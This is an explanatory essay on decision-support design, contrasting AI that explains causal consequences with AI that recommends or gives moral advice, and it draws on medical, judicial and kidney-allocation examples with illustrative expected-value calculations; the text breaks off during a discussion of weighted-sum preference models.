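# Dividing work between AI explanation and human moral judgement in decision support

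## What the division of work means

Decision support is software that informs a person's decision without formally making it. Hospitals use it to estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate, courts use it to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing, and child welfare agencies use it to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. The operator is the person who uses the system and makes or approves the decision, such as a doctor, judge or caseworker. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use. It also sets the operator's working conditions, such as how many cases to get through in a day.

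Decisions like these involve two kinds of question. Some are about what would happen if the operator chose one option or another. Others call for moral judgement about which outcomes, duties or claims matter, how much, and what ought to be done. One way to design decision support is to have the AI explain what causes what and where each option would lead, and leave the moral judgement and the decision to a person. This idea is older than computers. It depends on distinguishing several kinds of output that people often confuse.

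### Recommendations and two kinds of explanation

Suppose a surgeon is using software to help decide whether to operate. The software could give a recommendation, which names the option to take, such as "operate". It could give a model explanation, which explains why the system produced its output, for example that the patient's age and kidney function raised the score most. Or it could give a consequence explanation, which describes what each option would probably lead to, for example that about three in ten patients like this one would die with the operation and about five in ten without it.

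The last two are easy to confuse because both are called "explanation". Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, points out that an operator has to solve two problems at once, one about the world and one about the software. The doctor wants to know what is causing the symptoms. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI models intelligible, usually start from the AI's diagnosis and ask what produced it. A model explanation can be perfectly accurate about the software without helping the doctor understand the patient. For example, kidney function could contribute heavily to the score even if treating the kidneys wouldn't help.

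The surgeon needs the causal structure of the case, meaning what depends on what, including how the outcomes would change under a different action. Statistical explanation does not supply this, as Cox (2021) shows in *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* with a dataset of family heights. Fathers' heights statistically "explain" about 7.5% of the variation in their adult children's heights, which is useful for prediction. But suppose that tall men tend to marry tall women, and that only the mother's height has any effect. The father's height would predict the children's heights just as well, but changing it would not affect them. According to Cox, the vast majority of research on explainable AI has dealt with observations and predictions like these, and much less of it has dealt with why an action would make good outcomes more likely.

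A recommendation has a different problem, which is that it should rest on an estimate of consequences, but someone has already mixed that estimate with a view of what matters. A surgeon who sees only the word "operate" can't tell whether the operation is very safe or the designers put a very high value on survival. Cox would keep the recommendation and attach causal reasons to it. Under the division of work, the AI stops at the consequences and makes no recommendation. Miller would drop the recommendation too, and give evidence for and against each option instead.

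### The formula

Decision analysis, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, has a standard way of writing all this down. The expected value of an action *a* is

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*), summed over every outcome *o*.

The formula multiplies the probability (P) of each possible outcome by its utility (U), a number for how good or bad the outcome is, and adds up the results. Under the division of work, the AI supplies P and the person supplies U.

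Much of the difficulty on the AI's side lies in the "do". The notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and it marks the difference between seeing an action and carrying it out. Suppose an analyst counts how many patients in a hospital's records survived the operation. The surgeons may well have picked fitter patients, who would have done better anyway, and the count would then make the operation look more effective than it is. P(*o* | do(*a*)) is the probability of the outcome if the surgeon operates on this patient, regardless of what usually leads surgeons to operate. A randomised trial can estimate this directly, because chance decides who has the treatment. With records alone, an analyst has to make assumptions about why some patients had the operation and others didn't. So software can be excellent at predicting what happens to patients and still give the wrong probability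 for choosing between treatments.

The split between P and U also appears in less mathematical accounts of decision-making. Miller borrows a list of ten "cardinal decision issues" from the decision researchers Yates and Potworowski. One issue is which outcomes would follow from an action, and another is how much any stakeholder would care about them. The list calls the first issue "judgement", although it concerns probability rather than morality. But Miller also wants good tools to help people with values and trade-offs, so not everyone who would drop the recommendation divides the work exactly as the formula does.

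### A worked example

Here are some illustrative numbers for the surgeon's choice. They describe no real operation.

| | Alive and well | Alive with lasting harm | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the operation | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Without it | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The operation cuts the risk of death from 50% to 30%, but it also cuts the chance of surviving unharmed from 50% to 20%. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the lasting harm is, which no one can judge from the table.

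If "alive and well" is valued at 100, "dead" at 0 and "alive with lasting harm" at *x*, the expected value of operating is 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × *x* + 0.3 × 0, or 20 + 0.5*x*. The expected value of not operating is 0.5 × 100, or 50. Operating has the higher expected value only if 20 + 0.5*x* is more than 50, so *x* must be above 60.

Someone who puts *x* at 60 considers living with the harm for certain exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of full health and a 40% chance of death. A patient who dreads the harm might put *x* at 40. The operation is then worth 40 against 50, and the patient should decline it. Another patient, who wants above all to stay alive, might put *x* at 90, which makes the operation worth 65 against 50. Both patients used the same probabilities, and neither made a mistake.

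The system can report the tipping point of 60 without choosing *x*, but a system that recommends an option has to choose *x*, openly or otherwise. For instance, designers who build a system only to minimise deaths treat every survivor as equally well off, which amounts to setting *x* at 100. That system would give the wrong advice to the patient who put *x* at 40, even if all its probabilities were correct.

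The formula requires a U but does not specify who should provide it, so someone must also decide whose *x* to use. In medicine it would normally be the patient's, so part of the surgeon's task is to find it out. In a bail hearing, the defendant, possible victims and the public all have a stake, and none of them has an obvious right to set the number.

Reporting a tipping point resembles a proposal about scientific advice to governments. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, argues that scientists can give useful advice without promoting any social values of their own if they state the values as separate premises, in the form "if this is your goal, then this policy serves it". They can offer several such packages and leave the choice to politicians. Carrier contrasts this with the German Radiation Protection Commission, which in 2001 considered the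 possible hazards of long-term mobile phone use. The commission refused to recommend lower radiation limits as a precaution because it considered the desirable level of protection a political decision. This respected the line between facts and values, but in Carrier's view it also left the commission's work politically barren. A surgeon could likewise find a bare table of probabilities unhelpful. A tipping point such as "operate if *x* is above 60" is more useful and still leaves *x* open.

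### Where the idea comes from

The best-known early statement of the split is by the sociologist Max Weber (1904), in *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy*. Weber separates means from ends. Science can work out which means would achieve a given end, how likely they are to succeed, and what else they would bring about. It can therefore show people what they would lose, in other things they value, by reaching their goal. Weighing that loss is up to the person who acts, who chooses by conscience and a personal view of the world. "An empirical science cannot tell anyone what he should do," Weber writes. The adviser still has a fairly large role, because science can show that a goal is out of reach, that someone's values contradict each other, or that doing nothing also favours some values over others.

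In the 1960s the philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished three models of the relationship between experts and politicians. *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?* describes the first two. In the decisionist model, scientists tell politicians what means are available, and politicians set the goals on the basis of power and interests. In the technocratic model, every political question turns out to be factual, which leaves no values to decide about. *Technocratic Decision-Making in Times of Crisis?*, a study of Germany's handling of COVID-19, describes the third, pragmatic model as a repeated exchange in which experts and decision-makers translate between their two worlds. It treats the first two models as ideal types that only partly match reality, and the pragmatic model as more realistic.

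Software that names the option to take leans towards the technocratic model. An AI that supplies P to a person who supplies U is close to the decisionist model, so it faces the same well-known objection that people often don't know what they want until they see what it involves. *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) makes this objection about climate policy. In its hypothetical case, a government wants to keep warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible, and its carbon taxes and subsidies lead to a great deal of bioenergy. Growing the crops could push up food prices, and it changes land use, which could raise emissions again. The government then has to add food security to its goals and may have to reconsider the 2°C target itself.

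The same can happen at the bedside. A patient may have no settled *x* before hearing what the lasting harm is like to live with, and may revise it afterwards. The division of work still holds, since the AI can describe the consequences and the patient can value them. But P and U can't simply be worked out separately and then combined in the formula. The patient needs to be able to go back and ask for more information, including about outcomes nobody had listed.

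### Duties and rights

Some moral considerations don't fit comfortably into U. Suppose the patient who put *x* at 90 refuses the operation anyway. The formula still favours operating, 65 to 50, but the surgeon may not operate. Operating would be wrong because the patient hasn't consented, a reason that has little to do with how the patient ends up.

Counting "alive and well after forced surgery" as a separate outcome with a very low value would not repair the formula. If the penalty is finite, a large enough benefit would still justify the surgery, which is not how most people understand a right to refuse. If it is infinite, even a one-in-a-million chance of violating the right would rule out an action. The usual solution is to treat duties and rights as limits on which options are open, and to remove the forbidden ones before calculating anything. Weber similarly remarked that the ideals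 a person wants to realise and the obligations a person has to fulfil do not have the same status. So "the person supplies U" is shorthand, because the person also has to decide which options are permissible.

### Relying on the system too much or too little

The operator has to decide how far to trust the software, whatever it shows. Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over contrary information or one's own checking. This bias is a disposition, while overreliance is behaviour in a particular case and can have other causes. For example, a doctor with two minutes per patient may accept a wrong output without having any special trust in machines. According to Miller, researchers often attribute overreliance to automation bias, and underreliance to "algorithmic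 aversion", in which people reject advice from a machine that they would have accepted from a human.

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two forms of automation bias in settings such as aviation. People miss problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its bad advice. They also find the bias in work with newer AI tools. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

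Taking away the recommendation removes one thing to over-rely on, but people can still over-rely on the probabilities. Suppose the system in the surgeon's case is mistaken, and the operation in fact leaves 40% of patients with lasting harm and kills 40%. The true tipping point is then 75. A patient who puts *x* at 70 would see the reported tipping point of 60 and choose the operation, which is the worse option by that patient's own values (48 against 50), even though the moral judgement was entirely the patient's. Something similar happens if the system leaves an outcome off the list, because nobody thinks to ask how much it matters.

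### Where the views part

Supporters of the division think the best arrangement available is for an AI to explain consequences and a person to judge them. One rival view is that the AI should give moral advice too, because people's moral judgement is also fallible and would benefit from help. The other main rival view is that it is better to rely on safeguards that do not depend on the operator, because a busy person at a screen is a poor final safeguard.

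Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can describe causes without making moral judgements. Edenhofer and Kowarsch say no, and if they are right, P already contains some of U before the operator sees anything. A more practical question is whether explanations help people catch the system's errors, such as the wrong tipping point above. Even if they do, the operator might make the moral judgement in name only, if the choice of what to show largely determines the decision. When a patient dies after a decision that a surgeon and software made together, someone has to answer for it, and the three views differ on who that should be.

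## The case for AI that explains and people who judge

The two patients in the surgeon's example saw the same probabilities, but one put *x* at 40 and the other at 90, so they should make opposite choices. Supporters of dividing the work think such cases are normal and that software should leave room for them. They have four independent arguments, which don't all support quite the same kind of software.

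### People weigh outcomes differently

The most familiar argument comes from medicine, where reasonable people weigh the outcomes of a treatment differently. If software ranks treatments using weights its designers fixed in advance, patients who would have chosen different weights get a ranking based on somebody else's values.

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, made this argument about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that sorted cancer treatments into recommended, worth considering and not recommended. Watson ranked treatments by length of survival. Some people with a terminal illness prefer palliative care, which aims at comfort, to more chemotherapy, but their preference had no effect on the ranking. McDougall also worried that a ranked list looks like the answer to a medical question, so doctor and patient may not notice that it contains a value judgement.

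Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine two cancer patients, Hal and Sal, who are equally ill and have three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give each another six months, with a lot of suffering. Hal's affairs are settled. Sal's daughter will give birth in six months, and Sal wants to be there. Chemotherapy is probably good for Sal and bad for Hal, and no scan or blood test would reveal the difference. Similar choices arise in real clinics. *How do patients make decisions in the context of a multidisciplinary team*, a study of four head and neck cancer centres in England, notes that the best treatment can depend on whether the patient puts cure or quality of life first, and whether they care most about speech, swallowing or appearance.

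McDougall's remedy is "value-flexible" design. In an existing method, value-sensitive design, designers work out what matters to the people a technology will affect and take account of it throughout. McDougall thinks this method has mostly looked for values that a community shares, which doesn't help with Hal and Sal. A value-flexible system would take each patient's own goals as an input and rank the treatments accordingly. This differs somewhat from the division of work in the formula, because the patient supplies U but the software still combines it with P and produces a recommendation.

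Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, objects that McDougall confuses advice with decisions. Watson only gave advice, and the doctor and patient could bring in the patient's values when they made the decision. Di Nucci adds that doctors have long been able to pressure patients through the way they give advice, so it is odd to start worrying when software does it. McDougall had already answered part of this by arguing that a patient's values should shape the ranking from the start, because a patient who can only react to a finished list has a smaller role. Doctors' old habits may be just as bad, but software spreads them further, because a surgeon who overvalues survival misleads that surgeon's own patients, while a system with the same bias misleads patients in every hospital that uses it.

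Di Nucci thinks machine learning could take account of personal values better than overworked oncologists do, but worries that the advice may become opaque and no longer purely medical if the patient's values go into the calculation. That looks like a good reason to keep P and U apart, although Di Nucci doesn't put it that way.

Some of this can be tested. Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, borrow a measure called value congruence from research on patient decision aids, which help patients choose between treatments. Value congruence is how well a patient's choice matches the patient's values. If patients who saw a ranked list scored as well as patients who saw only the consequences, McDougall's worry would be much weaker.

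The argument is weaker when the consequences fall on many people. If each judge decides how much weight to give a defendant's liberty, two defendants with identical records can be treated differently because they had different judges. A single weighting chosen by a legislature might be fairer. Supporters can accept that, provided the legislature sets it openly rather than leaving a software company to set it by default.

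### Being told what is right

People learn most of what they know from testimony, that is, by believing something because someone else says it. Many philosophers think there is something wrong with relying on testimony about morality. Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, gives the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but comes to realise that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them further, she asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

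Nobody would mind if Eleanor had taken the friend's word on whether animals can suffer, but it seems odd to take the friend's word on whether eating them is wrong, even if the friend is right. The two questions divide in the same way as P and U, so an explanation of the oddity could also be a reason for software to describe consequences and leave the moral judgement to people.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, argues that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong without understanding why. On this account, understanding is a set of six abilities. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can draw the conclusion from the reasons and give the right reasons for the conclusion, and they can do both in similar cases. People develop abilities like these through practice, and a bare verdict doesn't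 supply them.

Hills thinks moral understanding matters partly because it helps people judge new cases correctly and lets them act for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone said it was right has done the right thing, but in Hills's view the action has no moral worth.

A caseworker whose software displays only "investigate this family" can't explain the advice to the parents, even if it is right. If the next family is the same except that a grandmother lives with them, the caseworker has to wait for the software again. A caseworker who sees what would probably happen with and without an investigation, and has to weigh the two, at least gets some practice at judging cases.

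Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that people take moral advice all the time and are often wise to. In one example, Susan can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new girl or bullying her. She has reason to suspect that she is making excuses for them, so she asks someone else. An adviser may also have more experience. Sliwa compares recognising unfairness to reading X-rays, which people get better at by looking at a lot of them. Sliwa thinks Eleanor's case seems odd for reasons that have nothing to do with moral testimony as such, including how controversial the ethics of eating meat is.

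Hills thinks a virtuous person would rarely defer to someone else, but concedes that people with poor moral judgement may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Deferring is also harder to object to when the decision affects somebody else. A patient would presumably rather have a surgeon who makes a good decision by deferring than one who understands but makes a bad decision.

Sliwa's own point about controversy gives supporters of the division a better argument. People disagree over how much danger to the public justifies jailing someone before trial about as much as they disagree over whether to eat meat, so even Sliwa's defence gives an operator little reason to trust a verdict on it. But these objections apply only to verdicts given without reasons. Hills does not object to moral advice that a person assesses critically, so an AI could still offer moral reasons for the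 operator to think through.

### Someone who can answer for the decision

A person who loses out in a serious decision can reasonably ask why. Supporters argue that this person deserves an answer from someone who made the decision and can defend it, and that an operator who only passed on a recommendation can't give that answer.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, uses an example to explain what it means to answer for a decision. Herbert, an executive, hires Abigail and rejects April, who complains of discrimination. He is accountable for the choice if blame or punishment would be appropriate, and answerable for it if he is the person in a position to explain or justify it. The choice is attributable to him if it reflects his own values. In another version, Herbert rejects April because the company's hiring software, which is biased against Black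 women, recommended it. He still has the final say, but if no one can see how the software works, he can tell April little more than what it recommended.

Muralidharan and colleagues describe a medical version. Alice has advanced cancer and wants to live another six months, until her granddaughter is born. Her doctor, Bob, would choose chemotherapy. Bob's software is designed to maximise quality-adjusted life-years, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year, and it recommends palliative care. Neither of them can find out why. Perhaps chemotherapy would cause Alice more pain than she could stand, or wouldn't keep her alive until the birth. Either would be a reason for her to change her mind. But the software may simply give more weight to comfort than she does.

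Making the software more reliable wouldn't solve this. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a doctor who doesn't discuss the options and tells the patient, in effect, "trust me, I've known you for thirty years". The doctor is right about what the patient wants, and the patient has every reason to believe that. The doctor's behaviour still seems wrong, because the decision belonged to the patient.

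One objection is that people are black boxes too. A surgeon may not know what led to a decision and may think of the reasons afterwards. Muralidharan and colleagues, responding to people who want more transparent algorithms, argue that the patient needs a sound line of reasoning to check against their own values, whether or not that reasoning produced the decision.

That supports the surgeon, but it also supports the software, because a language model can write out a line of reasoning too. Supporters therefore also need the premise that answering for a decision includes listening to the reply and changing the decision if the reply is good. Software can generate a response to Alice's objection, but someone with authority over her treatment still has to accept that she is right and book the chemotherapy.

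### Tracking and tracing

The most general argument comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many people wanted humans to keep "meaningful" control of the weapons, but it was unclear what made control meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing, which they adapted from a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza about when people are responsible for their actions. Roughly, in that theory, a person must be able to respond to reasons, and the process behind the decision must be the person's own.

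Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The "system" includes the operator and the screen as well as the software. Whether it tracks those reasons depends on how it would behave if the reasons or facts were different. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity.

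A system can give correct answers by relying on irrelevant features. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Surgical software has a similar fault if it rates an operation as safe only because the surgeons in its records chose fit patients for it.

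A system can also fail to track moral reasons. If a patient's *x* falls from 90 to 40, the decision should change from operating to not operating. If the software always minimises deaths and the surgeon always follows it, the decision stays the same, so together they fail to track what the patient cares about.

Tracing requires, according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, that every outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who has a proper moral understanding of what the system does. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible for it because of the earlier choice to drink. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also ask for technical understanding, so a person who supervises an automated car without knowing the traffic rules would not qualify.

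Giving someone the title of supervisor isn't enough to make them responsible. Kozlovski discusses the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 with a test driver on board. Arbitrarily naming the driver as responsible would not satisfy tracing, because the responsible person also needs suitable training and a practical chance to act. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues similarly say that responsibility should be in proportion to a person's ability and authority to control the system. A surgeon who gets a one-word recommendation and two minutes to decide has authority over the system but little ability to control it.

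The argument for the division is that serious decisions should be under meaningful human control, which is much easier to achieve when software explains consequences to a person. The patient's reasons affect the outcome through the conversation with the surgeon, who knows what was at stake. When a recommendation contains hidden fixed weights, the surgeon first has to discover them.

This argument has a serious gap, because neither condition requires the human to be the operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of designers, legislators or policymakers instead. An automatic speed camera could probably meet both conditions. Supporters have to add that in some decisions the relevant reasons come to light only in the individual case. That is convincing for Alice, whose reason is a birth in six months, but much less so for speeding. Meaningful human control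 also doesn't guarantee good decisions, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can meet their conditions and still serve bad goals.

Kozlovski adds that the relevant reasons don't always favour one option. A patient may be unable to say whether life with the lasting harm is better or worse than the gamble, however long they think about it. Then there is nothing definite to track, and the surgeon can't point to a decisive reason afterwards. This is a problem for software that explains as well as for software that recommends. But a patient who sees the consequences can at least tell that the choice is open, which they couldn't tell from software that only said "operate".

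### Designs that leave the judgement open

The simplest design lists the consequences of each option. The developers decide which options and outcomes to include, and the software estimates how likely each outcome is under each option. The operator sees the results side by side, ideally with some indication of how uncertain they are. The table for the surgeon's operation is an example. This design fits what *Ethics of AI in Medicine* calls the informative model, in which the doctor provides information and the patient provides values. In other models, the doctor helps the patient identify those values or deliberates with the patient about what to do. A list of probabilities doesn't do either, so the doctor has to.

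A more helpful screen also shows the tipping point as a question, such as "Would you rather live with this harm for certain, or take a 60% chance of full health and a 40% chance of death?" Patients don't need an exact *x* to answer; being sure that it is well above 60, for example, is enough.

Muralidharan and colleagues propose a similar, hypothetical system called "Justifiable AI". One AI recommends a treatment, and another writes out what a patient would have to value for the recommendation to be right. In Alice's case, the second AI explains that chemotherapy would add only six months to her life and moderately reduce its quality. Alice answers that six months is all she wants, so she and Bob ignore the recommendation. This design keeps the recommendation but makes the value judgement behind it easy to reject.

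Tipping points are harder to use when there are more outcomes. Suppose the 50% of patients who survive the operation with lasting harm fall into two groups: 30% have chronic pain, valued at *x*, and 20% lose the use of an arm, valued at *y*. The expected value of operating is now 20 + 0.3*x* + 0.2*y*, so operating is better only if 0.3*x* + 0.2*y* is more than 30. If *y* is 60, *x* must be above 60. If *y* is 30, *x* must be above 80. There is no longer a single tipping point to show the patient, and with five or six outcomes few people could make sense of the inequality.

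Another solution is to let the user set the weights, as in McDougall's value-flexible design. The patient answers questions or moves sliders, and the software recalculates the ranking. This works for any number of outcomes, but someone has to obtain the weights. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that a questionnaire that captured everything a patient cares about would be too long to use, while a standard set of values would miss people who don't fit it. Preferences can also change overnight. A patient who doesn't want six more months of suffering may feel differently on learning that a daughter is pregnant.

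In *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026) warn against treating an AI's guess at the weights as a substitute for the patient's own account when the patient can give one. They cite a review of 67 studies on AI and patient values, in which many of the tools predicted what patients would want but few helped patients think about their priorities.

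Miller proposes a different design, "evaluative AI", and introduces it with two imaginary friends. Bluster always says what to do, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what the person is considering and gives evidence for and against each option they want to discuss. Only three of more than 100 people surveyed during a talk preferred Bluster, but this is weak evidence about what a tired doctor would do.

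Miller sketches a screen for diagnosing skin lesions. There are seven possible diagnoses, and the software highlights the three that are reasonably likely without indicating which is most likely. The doctor picks one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The lesion's colour, scarring, position on the back and occasional bleeding count in favour of this diagnosis. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then examine the other diagnoses in the same way before deciding.

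Miller thinks the evidence against a view matters most. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly formed a view and then looked for evidence that it was wrong. Software that only gives reasons for its own recommendation does little to help people find such evidence.

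Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI doesn't help to determine the values of the people affected. The skin lesion has a correct diagnosis, which evidence can support or undermine, but no amount of evidence will establish that a patient's *x* is 40. To help with a choice of treatment, an evaluative screen would need to add the tipping point or something like it.

### The operation on two screens

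Suppose the surgeon's software makes recommendations designed only to minimise deaths. It displays "operate" and perhaps adds that age and kidney function affected the result most. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study of physicians, takes its title from a complaint about this sort of advice.

To use the screen well, the surgeon has to find out two things it doesn't show: what the software is designed to achieve and what would happen without the operation. The surgeon then has to ask what the patient wants, notice any conflict with the recommendation, and be willing to overrule it. But the surgeon can skip all of this and click "accept", and a patient whose *x* is 40 then has an operation that it would have been better to decline.

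An evaluative screen for the same choice could look like this.

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | The risk of death falls from 50% to 30% | 50% of patients survive with lasting harm, and only 20% are alive and well |
| Don't operate | 50% of patients are alive and well, and none has the lasting harm | 50% of patients die |

If the surgeon's first thought is to operate, the surgeon selects that option and reads the case against it. The surgeon then has to check whether the figures suit this patient, who may be frailer than the people in the data, explain what the lasting harm is like to live with, and find out which side of 60 the patient is on. If the patient asks about something that isn't in the table, such as how long recovery takes, the surgeon has to find that out too. Finally, the surgeon and patient have to decide for themselves, because the software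 hasn't offered a decision.

### Time, effort and skill

If the longer conversation adds ten minutes per patient, a surgeon who sees twelve patients in a day needs two extra hours. The conversation is also more tiring. Miller doubts that evaluative AI would reduce the mental effort of a decision, and expects people to like it less than software that gives them an answer. They may also ignore the evidence, as many already ignore recommendations and explanations. Miller hopes they won't, mainly because the design gives people more control and follows the way they naturally make decisions.

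The operator needs more skill as well. A surgeon who can follow a recommendation can't necessarily explain a 30% risk to a frightened person, or draw out what that person cares about without suggesting the answer. Some patients will find the question about gambles baffling or upsetting and will ask what the surgeon would do. A person who weighs several probabilities in their head may also get the arithmetic wrong, and then the choice won't reflect their values either. Showing the tipping point helps with the arithmetic when only one or two values need to be settled.

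Much of the burden falls on the deployer. Di Palma and colleagues point out that clinicians can't oversee software meaningfully if their organisation gives them neither the information nor the time to inspect its output. A hospital that installs an evaluative screen but keeps its ten-minute appointments will probably get hurried decisions.

Miller proposes evaluative AI only for medium- or high-stakes decisions that come up fairly rarely, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. Miller accepts that recommendations may work better when an organisation has to make decisions at scale. A decision about an operation that a patient can consider for a week fits Miller's description well, but sorting hundreds of calls a day at a child welfare hotline does not, although the stakes for each family may be just as high.

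## The case for AI that also gives moral advice

An evaluative screen can show the surgeon and the patient what each option would lead to, but they still have to weigh the outcomes, and people are often bad at that. The first rival view is that AI should help with the weighing too.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people regularly fall short of their own moral standards. People misjudge the facts, for instance because fearing an outcome makes it seem more likely. Their judgements conflict with principles they sincerely hold, as when racist intuitions distort the judgements of committed egalitarians. Even when they judge well, they may be too weak-willed or too angry to act on it. Governments are also inconsistent. In the 1990s, Zaire and India imposed military quarantines in response to bubonic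 plague, but nobody did so for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which cause more illness and death. Giubilini and Savulescu attribute this difference to the way a sudden outbreak grips people's attention.

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) name ignorance, confusion and bias as sources of error in moral judgement, and use the allocation of donated kidneys as a test case for correcting them with AI. On this view, a surgeon at the end of a night shift may understand the probabilities and still give too little weight to what the patient wants. If software could point that out, restricting it to probabilities would waste that ability. Even Hills accepts that some people do better to defer on moral questions.

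### Advice from the user's own values

In Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal, the user gives the software moral criteria, and the software gathers the relevant facts and works out which option best fits those criteria. Someone who cares about animal welfare could ask it which eggs to buy. Many people couldn't state their criteria, so the software could also question them about particular cases, work out rules from their answers and store them. It could rank all the options instead of naming only the best one.

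The advice always implicitly takes the form "if these are your principles, then this is what you ought to do". Carrier's scientific advisers use the same form but leave the choice of principles open, while the artificial moral advisor already has the user's principles and draws the conclusion. In the formula, the user supplies a rough U, and the software fills in the details, combines it with P and makes a recommendation.

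Giubilini and Savulescu model their artificial moral advisor on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can keep them all in mind, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, which judges from a single standpoint, the advisor would judge from the user's. A panel of moral experts would install filters so that the software never advised killing or stealing, even though this would make it useless in the rare cases where either is justified. Within those limits, there could be different versions of the advisor, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one.

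Some of the advice would be unwelcome. Utilitarians think people should do whatever produces the most good overall, so the software might advise a utilitarian user to give most of their income to charity. The user could then give more, or decide that utilitarianism is too demanding. Giubilini and Savulescu count this as a benefit because it brings the user closer to reflective equilibrium, a state in which someone has adjusted their principles and their judgements about particular cases until they fit together.

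### Questions instead of verdicts

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, think this leaves the user too passive. Once the user has chosen some values, they only have to accept or reject the results. They don't have to understand how the values lead to the advice, so if the software stopped working, their judgement might be little better than before. The design also doesn't encourage them to question the values.

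Their alternative is an assistant that works like Socrates, who questioned people about their beliefs instead of telling them what to think. The user proposes a decision first and makes the final one. In between, the software asks questions such as "Why?", "What do you mean by this word?" and "Are you aware that these two claims contradict each other?" It checks factual claims against databases, points out fallacies, and warns users who are tired or hungry that this is a bad time to decide.

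Suppose a member of a hospital's transplant committee thinks a heavy drinker should wait behind other patients. If the member had listed personal responsibility as an important value, the artificial moral advisor would rank the drinker lower. The Socratic assistant would ask whether the member expects the new kidney to fail or blames the patient for past drinking. If the member expects the kidney to fail, the assistant would check the evidence. If the member blames the patient, it might ask whether they would say the same about someone who had damaged a kidney in a skiing accident.

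This takes much longer than reading a recommendation, and it isn't as neutral as it sounds. Lara and Deckers want the assistant to be free of bias towards any ethical theory, but they also want it to press users for an ultimate criterion that makes all their judgements coherent. That conflicts with the view, which some people hold after careful thought, that there are several basic duties and no master principle. In the same paper, they argue that "it is good to be consistent" is a substantive judgement and not a truth of logic. By their own argument, then, the assistant has a built-in value that users didn't choose, though most would probably accept it.

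### Learning someone's values from their choices

An adviser that applies people's values first has to find out what they are. The usual method is to show someone many pairs of options and record which they choose. In the kidney version, there is one kidney and two patients, who differ in features such as the years of life they would gain, how many dependents they have and how long they have waited. A simple model gives each patient a score:

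score = *w*₁ × years gained + *w*₂ × dependents + *w*₃ × years waiting + …

The weights (*w*) stand for how much the person cares about each feature. A common formula then turns the two scores into a probability that the person will choose patient A over patient B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the probability that the person chooses A is 50%. If A is two points ahead, it is about 88%. The computer finds the weights that make the person's actual choices most probable, and can then predict their choices about patients they have never seen.

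In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public to find out whether people think like this. To some extent they do. Participants ranked the features by importance, and a few added up points for each patient. But half of the participants used thresholds or other methods that a weighted sum can't represent. One participant counted dependents as a yes-or-no matter, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Others thought dependents mattered only if they were young.

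Suppose someone would give up six years of expected life to favour a patient with at least one dependent, but no more years for a second dependent. A weighted sum has to give each dependent the same weight, so each might count as three years.

| Choice | What the person would choose | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A: 10 years gained, 1 dependent. B: 14 years gained, none | A (16 against 14) | B (14 against 13) |
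| A: 10 years gained, 2 dependents. B: 12 years gained, 1 dependent | B (18 against 16) | A (16 against 15) |

The model makes opposite errors in the two cases, so changing the weight on dependents to correct one would make the other worse.

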